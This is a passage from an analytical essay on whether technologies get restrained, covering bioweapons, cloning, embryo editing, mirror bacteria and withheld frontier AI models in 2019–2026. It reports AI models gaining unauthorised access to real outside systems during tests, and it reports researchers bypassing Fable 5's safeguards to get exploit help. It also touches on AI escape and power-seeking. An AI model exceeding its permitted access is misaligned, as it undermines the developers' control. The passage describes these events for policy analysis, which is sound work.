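The history fits the pessimistic view that a ban without verification restrains only those who would have stopped anyway. The United States had given up its weapons before the treaty existed, and Britain had ended its offensive work in the 1950s. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons and built them. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s although it was a party to the treaty. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, also ran one, and UN inspectors uncovered it only because Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to let them in.

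But the treaty may also have made the weapons illegitimate, so that most governments never seriously considered them. Richard Guthrie, who follows the negotiations in Geneva, argues this in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). He grants that the Convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared. The Convention now has 189 members (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. Individuals or small groups carried out the best-known attacks since then, such as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

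The lack of use is weaker evidence of the treaty's success than it seems. States also hardly used biological weapons between 1945 and 1972, when several had them and the Geneva Protocol banned using them in war but not owning them. If the weapons are as unreliable as Nixon's advisers thought, armies would have avoided them anyway.

It is also hard to be sure how many countries have a secret programme. Suppose each programme has a 5% chance of being discovered in any given year. A single programme would then have about a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten years, but five would have only about an 8% chance of all staying hidden. Ten years without a discovery is therefore decent evidence against there being many secret programmes, but very little evidence against there being one or two. Governments can also suspect programmes that don't exist. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States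 claimed that Iraq had restarted its biological weapons work, but the teams that searched the country afterwards found no such programme.

Government records would be better evidence. If the treaty matters, the archives should contain cases in which officials wanted the weapons, could have made them, and decided against it because of the treaty or the disgrace of being caught. If it doesn't, officials who rejected the weapons should have cited mainly their cost and usefulness. The American records of 1969 contain both kinds of reason, but they date from before the treaty. Another test is to compare treaty members with non-members that have similar enemies and means. Fewer programmes among the members would be evidence that the treaty matters, but countries that want the weapons may be less likely to join, which would produce the same pattern.

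A clearly useful biological weapon would be the most informative test of the ban. So far, the ban has mostly required governments to forgo weapons they didn't much want, so nobody knows whether it would hold if scientists found a way to make such weapons reliable and easy to confine. If governments still complied, that would be strong evidence that a weapon's illegitimacy alone can restrain them.

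The Soviet case gives some support to both views. The treaty did not stop the programme, but it forced the Soviet Union to hide it, which was expensive and meant that the weapons could not openly deter anyone. The ban probably worked on the many governments with weak motives and failed with the few whose motives were strong. For biological weapons this was a real achievement, since fewer arsenals mean fewer chances of an accident or a war. The same partial success would be worth much less against an AI system that could destroy humanity on its own, because a single secret programme like Biopreparat would be enough to build one.

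### Fifty years of trying to add verification

Members of the Convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification in the 1990s. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the proposed visits would put the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories at risk without catching a determined cheat. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because making bomb material requires distinctive facilities, while much of the equipment for making biological weapons is also used in medicine and industry.

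Verification did not return to the agenda until 2022, when a conference of the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes "possible legally-binding measures". Despite the cautious wording, some delegations object that an effective verification system would have to be binding, while others think a binding core might need voluntary additions. According to CBW Events, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" at the August 2026 session.

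Delegations also disagree about what to verify. In February the United States proposed focusing on the promises not to make biological weapons and to destroy existing ones. Others wanted to cover the whole treaty, including its promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over that promise between countries that want easier access to materials and technology and countries that insist on their right to refuse exports.

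The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks. That agreement is provisional and lapses if they fail to adopt the whole report. They have one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

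Even if the talks succeeded, they would not bring inspections. The members agree that their next review conference, in 2027, should set up another working group, on compliance and verification, which would discuss what a system of checks might include. The review conference after that is not due until 2032. Meanwhile, the science is moving quickly. The chair of the talks, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates in August that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a widening gap between what people can do with biology and their ability to prevent its misuse.

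## Human cloning, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Governments decide whether to make biological weapons, but much other disputed research in biology starts with a few scientists and their funders. Biologists have so far refrained from cloning people, nearly all have refrained from creating babies with edited genes, and some have given up plans to build a new kind of bacterium. Of the three, the bacterium has the most in common with dangerous AI, because it might kill people everywhere, including whoever made it. Cloning has the least, because a cloned child would endanger nobody else.

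### Human cloning

In July 1996 researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They removed the genetic material from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. They got one lamb from 277 fused eggs. Biologists have since cloned cattle, horses, cats and dogs, and pet owners can have a dog cloned for about $50,000.

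Monkeys were harder to clone. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, after putting 79 embryos into 21 surrogates. The team had cloned them from fetal cells, and two monkeys it cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. Scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, but they did not try to start a pregnancy. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, though a skilled team could probably do it today if it found enough women to donate eggs and carry the embryos, and accepted many miscarriages and perhaps the deaths of some babies.

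Human cloning is banned in some places but not others. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits cloning people, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and China criminalized implanting cloned embryos in 2021. The United States has no federal law against human cloning, although some states do, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that any attempt would need its permission. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on countries to prohibit human cloning in a non-binding declaration. The vote was 84 to 34, with countries divided partly over cloning embryos for research.

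Some people were willing to clone a human. In 2001 two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, announced that they would do so. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl. None of them produced proof that they had cloned anyone. Apparently, none of the teams with the skill to clone a human wanted to.

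Determinists such as the founders of Mechanize reply that cloning gives nobody a quick advantage. A clone starts life as a baby, so a government that wanted copies of its best physicists would have to wait more than twenty years, and the copies might not choose physics. No country falls behind by refusing. This is largely right, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would give up something that could make them rich or powerful within a year. But the trade in cloned pets suggests that a few rich people would pay for a cloned child. A technology can therefore have willing customers and still go unbuilt for decades, which is evidence against the simple view that people make whatever they can.

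The determinists can also say that only a generation has passed. If cloning a person became feasible when Dolly's creators announced her birth in February 1997, and the chance of somebody doing it was 10% each year, the chance of no clone by now would be only about 5%. At 3% a year, it would be 41%. If cloning a person became feasible only with the monkeys of 2018, even a yearly chance of 10% would leave a 39% chance of no clone so far. The absence of a human clone is therefore good evidence of a low yearly chance only if cloning a person has been possible since the 1990s, which the difficulty of cloning monkeys makes doubtful.

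### Asilomar, a pause that ended in rules

Scientists who want to restrain their own field usually take as their model a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into that of another. Some feared that a bacterium or virus altered in this way might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. At Asilomar, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that sorted experiments by danger.

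The pause lasted only seven months for most experiments, and nobody had meant it to be permanent. Officials later relaxed the rules as the experiments proved safer than people had feared, and by 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by altered bacteria. In Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), the historian Luis Campos warns against nostalgia for the meeting. He says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides and that participants started drafting guidelines only after the lawyers among them brought up liability. Conditions also favoured the pause, since only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, many of them depended on public money, and everyone could expect to get back to work soon.

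### One scientist who went ahead

In 2012 biologists described a gene-editing tool called CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's own repair machinery can change the sequence there. Doctors can use it on a patient's blood or liver, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. If doctors edit an embryo, the child may pass the change on to later generations.

Experts opposed heritable gene editing early on. In October 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee advised that doctors should alter human genes only "without enacting modifications for descendants", UN News (2015) reported. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such editing, the committee's draft report called for a moratorium.

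Three years later, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The medical case was weak. The father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep fathers from passing it on. The editing was also imperfect, since He altered both copies of the target gene in one twin and only one in the other. Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some advised against them, but none warned the public.

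One scientist with a small team was able to edit human embryos against the consensus of his field. He needed no large plant or rare material, because fertility clinics already carry out most of the steps. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded a company to develop embryo editing, estimated that the procedure could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

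He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium. That June the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but Russia's health ministry said it was too early to allow it. A third child from He's experiment was born in 2019, and no other edited babies are publicly known.

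Fear of prison can't be the only reason others held back, because the technique was also still unreliable. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't tell whether the rest were edited correctly.

Few couples need embryo editing, either. Most people who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would be almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. Restraint has also been easier because it covers only changes that children inherit, which leaves researchers and companies plenty of other uses for CRISPR. In 2023, for example, American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease.

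### The companies that want to follow

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anybody wanting to take it into clinics until 2025, when several companies appeared. Manhattan Project, co-founded by Cathy Tie, was the first to announce such plans. Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. The same month, Tie started Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that it was testing its technology in cells by September.

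Every year for about a decade, Congress has added a paragraph to its spending bills that keeps the FDA from considering any trial in which a woman would carry an edited embryo. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change that paragraph. Harrington's company, Preventive, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, who co-founded another biotechnology company, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, which he thought could take one or two years with enough money. A month earlier, the leaders of three societies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium and estimated that the necessary safety research would take much longer than a decade.

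Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, takes the determinist view, and her words give Kleeman's profile *'There is no way to stop this'* (2026) its title. But according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way past the federal restrictions. People wouldn't need to look for gaps in the law or for friendlier countries if the law had no effect. Patents also hold companies back. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newest and most precise forms of CRISPR, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

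These barriers might not survive a large increase in demand. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that preventing disease was hardly a reason to edit embryos, because so few couples need it, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Intelligence depends on many genes and on the environment, so experts doubt that editing would raise it much. If it did, parents would face competitive pressure like that on AI developers. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would edit their children reluctantly, because others were doing it. Embryo editing hasn't yet offered parents smarter children, so nobody knows whether the restraint since 2018 would hold under that pressure.

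### Why some biologists gave up on mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps, and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once. Scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

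For a time, some researchers wanted to build mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The group hoped to learn how life began and to use the bacteria to make new drugs. The foundation then gave a group of researchers a grant to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts it at $3 million. Chinese and European agencies also funded mirror biology.

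None of the scientists at the 2019 meeting was an immunologist. The doubts came from outside that group, after the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror cells. In February 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him. In late 2023 and early 2024 a larger group tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells could threaten humanity's survival. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant.

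*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the warning in *Science* that December, with a 299-page technical report. Two of the 38 authors were Nobel laureates, and several had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They wrote that most of them had doubted the danger at first. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologists who back the warning add that they don't call for bans "often or lightly". Their position is persuasive partly because some of them were warning about their own research rather than somebody else's. Glass, for example, had to accept that much of his work over twenty years might help somebody cause a catastrophe.

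Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might not detect mirror bacteria or fight them off. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues concluded that the bacteria could find enough food outside the laboratory in substances that have no left or right form. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through the environment and keep causing deadly infections in many species, including humans. A laboratory could design a strain that needed artificial nutrients to live, but accidents happen, and somebody else could remove the safeguard.

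The benefits of mirror bacteria look small compared with the risks. Mirror molecules might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them more safely without bacteria. Anyone who built a mirror organism would also have no protection if it escaped, so even a scientist who cares only about their own family has good reason not to build one, whatever other laboratories do, if they believe the warning. Esvelt argues that a small economic gain could not justify even a risk of losing humanity's entire future.

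Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability was at least a decade away and would take large investments. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues) repeated the common estimate of ten to thirty years. The guide isn't entirely independent support, since one of its authors also signed the original warning.

### Doubts about the danger and the limits

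Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and mostly die out. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compares limits on the research to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". He told Ornes that the danger ranked about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, though he also wants more study. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that fear of them should not delay useful medicine.

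Other critics point out that some sugar chains on cell surfaces exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system copes with both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was also unworried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. His reasoning is plausible, but it concerns an organism that nobody has observed.

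Scientists could settle part of the disagreement without building a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants them to test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules. His computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland says the evidence that they would escape the immune system is less certain.

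Adamala and colleagues want most research on mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions. Ellington's comparison with the transistor would be a fair objection if they wanted to ban the molecules, but they ask for a ban on trying to create a mirror organism and on making a complete set of its genes or proteins. Banning attempts to create the organism would hold back science very little if Zhu is right that it is out of reach, and might prevent a catastrophe if he is wrong.

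The dispute is more serious over mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version might produce drugs more cheaply than chemists can. Zhu wants to develop one for this reason, and thinks it would still be far from a living cell. Adamala would stop before making one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but he could accept them if researchers never put them into a cell. A ban would block a potentially useful tool, and whether it is justified depends on how hard the later steps are, which the experts disagree about.

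### What the warning has changed

The research appears to have stopped. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) also reported that no group was known to be working on it. At a conference at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks.

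The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders in the United States have since announced that they won't pay for work aimed at a mirror organism. Britain's main public funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Refusing money strongly restrains a project that needs large investments over many years, but it would have done little to stop He Jiankui, whose experiment was cheap.

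International bodies have mostly given advice. The UNESCO committee that had opposed heritable editing in 2015 recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. In February, the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. At a panel in Geneva, the adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The US National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) uses a mirror microbe as a hypothetical example of why officials may need to discuss rules before a technology exists.

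None of this binds anyone who disagrees. In February 2026 Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium even on research that leads directly to mirror life, which he considers an uncontroversial first step. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe says that many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be enough. Many others think it is too early to act, and she would like them to say what signs would show that it was time.

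Waiting is risky because some of the work needed to make a mirror organism is also work that biologists have good reasons to continue. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules for medicine, while other researchers are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. The UN board warns that this progress could make mirror life cheaper and bring it within reach of more people. The two signatories in Think Global Health find it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a determined terrorist once the technology exists, so they and their colleagues want rules that keep several of the steps difficult and expensive. RAND's researchers have collected proposals for new rules, including a ban on mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Convention allows research for peaceful purposes, which is what the scientists of 2019 intended to do.

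## AI models that were built and held back from release

Biologists gave up mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could have made them, whereas AI developers have more often built models and then withheld them from the public. The US government now has a say in how long they do so. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, calls this arrangement a de facto licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June 2026 had called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licence. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but had still not published it when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

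Conner, who works at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues this more fully in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks that no single step created a licence, but that the government now in effect decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Fortune (2026) similarly described a licensing regime that officials deny having and whose rules they seem to make up as they go. The White House maintains that companies alone decide when to release a model. Either way, the dispute is about deployment, because requiring a licence to release a model does not stop a company from training it or using it in-house.

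### GPT-2 and LaMDA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam, so it published only a small version and withheld the full model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

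In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. They said it had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many people concluded that the fear had been exaggerated, or was even a publicity stunt. OpenAI had also described the delay as an experiment in how laboratories might handle more dangerous models later. The result was discouraging, since OpenAI's caution made a difference for only about six months before two people with a modest budget released a model of their own.

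Google held back a chatbot for longer. It presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but offered the public only a few narrow demonstrations, starting in August 2022. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a wider release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021. Google may also have had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions could draw people away from its search advertising.

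OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to CNBC, Google's leaders told staff that December that a large company risked more than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. Even so, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and began letting the public use it in March. Competition had ended Google's restraint in less than four months, as the race models predict for a developer that holds back mainly because its rivals are doing the same.

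### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. In the system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill can help people repair software or attack it, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The company's safety policy did not require this restricted release, and in the card Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low.

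According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first users of Claude Mythos Preview were eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the same day that some of them could use the model through Amazon's cloud service. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities.

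Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that it passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners. The public therefore gained most of the new abilities within nine weeks, while the most dangerous ones stayed restricted. Anthropic has since limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations too, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page.

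In April, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that a newer model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while writing about a third as much text. On this measure, the defenders' head start over the next developer was therefore less than three months.

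The head start over everyone else lasts until open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against this extrapolation because it measured the lag before the jumps in capability in April.

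A July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggests that catching up might take longer, at least on the hardest tasks. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave the model 41 chances to develop an attack that takes full control of its target (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never succeeded, while the best models succeeded 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done that before.

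### The government steps in

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on the market, the Commerce Department applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) plays down the danger. It reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. The government was angrier about how Anthropic had behaved than about the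 danger. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested it. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable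 abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of why the government lifted the controls, though officials could also cite the new filter as a reason for doing so.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners, on 26 June, and told officials who they were. The company objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending their systems. After CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI got a "green light" for a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though a White House official denied that it needed or received permission. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

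| Model | Who held it back | How long the public waited | What ended the wait | Had a rival matched it by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 9 months | OpenAI saw little misuse | Yes, with a model of the same size |
| LaMDA | Google | 22 months | The success of ChatGPT | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | New safeguards | Not clearly, though GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump |
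| Fable 5 | US government | 19 days without access | A new filter and promises to the government | Yes for the behaviour at issue, less clearly overall |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | Government tests | Yes on ExploitBench, by Mythos Preview |

In all five cases, the public eventually got the model or a close relative of it, and the waits in 2026 lasted weeks instead of months. But the list leaves out any model that a company built and never announced. New safeguards also helped end two of the three recent delays, so these cases offer little evidence about what happens to models that nobody can make safe enough to sell. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases of new frontier models may be a harder test of whether models stay unreleased.

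### Why an unreleased model can still do harm

Holding a model back works best against misuse by outsiders. Criminals can't hack with a model they can't use, and even a few months' delay may let defenders fix the worst security flaws. Withholding a model protects much less against the developer's own use of it, or against a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Before allowing widespread internal use, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems. This was its first such review. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers use Fable and the unreleased Mythos to automate much of their work on new AI. Outsiders can't use Fable this way because its safeguards block frontier AI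 development.

A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build the next one, and may pull further ahead because its rivals have to work with weaker tools. Secrecy also makes joint restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A government that learns about a model only when the company wants to sell it may learn too late to influence the company's own use of it.

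Thieves could also copy the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable hard drive, so it is far easier to smuggle than bomb material. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Stealing weights from a company that gives them to nobody should be much harder. But once the weights are out, as UK AISI notes about open-weight models, the developer can no longer monitor users, withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

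A model can also affect the world while its developer is still testing it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had wrongly believed that the tests were cut off from the internet. One of the models was an internal research model, and another was an early version of a model it later released. The incidents resemble the "unintentional deployment" that Carlsmith described, although the models were attempting their assigned tasks and did limited damage. A far more capable system that made the same mistake, or tried to escape, could do much more damage.

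Finally, it is much easier to reverse a decision not to release a model than a decision not to build one. South Africa would have needed years to replace the bombs it gave up, but Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day after the controls ended. A developer that has already paid for training can start earning from a model almost immediately, so it has a constant incentive to release it. A new chief executive or a bad quarter might be enough to make it do so.

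### The view that use spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think arguments like these put too much weight on what AI can do in a laboratory. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing better methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors.

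Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons. A hospital or bank can't hand important decisions to a new system before testing it, training staff and satisfying regulators. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These delays give society many chances to notice and fix problems.

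Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that might seek power. They argue that an AI system needs power as well as ability to cause a catastrophe, and that people decide how much power to give it. Before anyone put it in charge of something important, it would have to prove reliable at less important work, where its faults should show. They also doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers do. Project Glasswing fits that advice quite well, even though it relied on keeping the model from most people.

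If they are right, another long stage lies between humanity being able to build dangerous AI and a catastrophe, and that stage is easier to control than research. But the two have since narrowed their claim. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of general AI. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it were built and put into use soon, and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI progress inside a company.

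### How quickly people put the models of 2026 to work

For the economy as a whole, the slow view still looks reasonable. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year, which is very large for such a young company but only about 0.2% of American output. Fable 5 became available to the public in June, but hospitals and banks had not reorganised around it by July.

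AI companies adopt new models far faster than hospitals do. Anthropic put Mythos Preview into widespread internal use after a one-day review, without having to retrain an industry or persuade a regulator. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this use already matters. AI companies are unusually easy places to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, but they are also where people would build dangerous AI, so slow adoption in hospitals would do little to delay it.

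Hacking is another exception. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws while only a few people had access to it. An attacker with a similar model would not have to wait for wider adoption either. Average adoption rates are useful for predicting when a technology will change most people's jobs, but the danger from a system that could threaten everyone depends on its fastest and least careful user.

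The events of June give mixed evidence on whether society controls how AI is used. The government took two leading models off the market within days, faster than sceptics of regulation might have expected. But it had no comparable way to recall an open-weight model from computers around the world, and its later framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Conner wants Congress to replace the unpublished arrangement with clear rules and review by the courts, and lawmakers have begun to propose such rules. These would make control over releases more predictable, but a developer could still use a dangerous model itself before asking permission to release it.

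## AI companies that slowed their own work, 2023 to 2026

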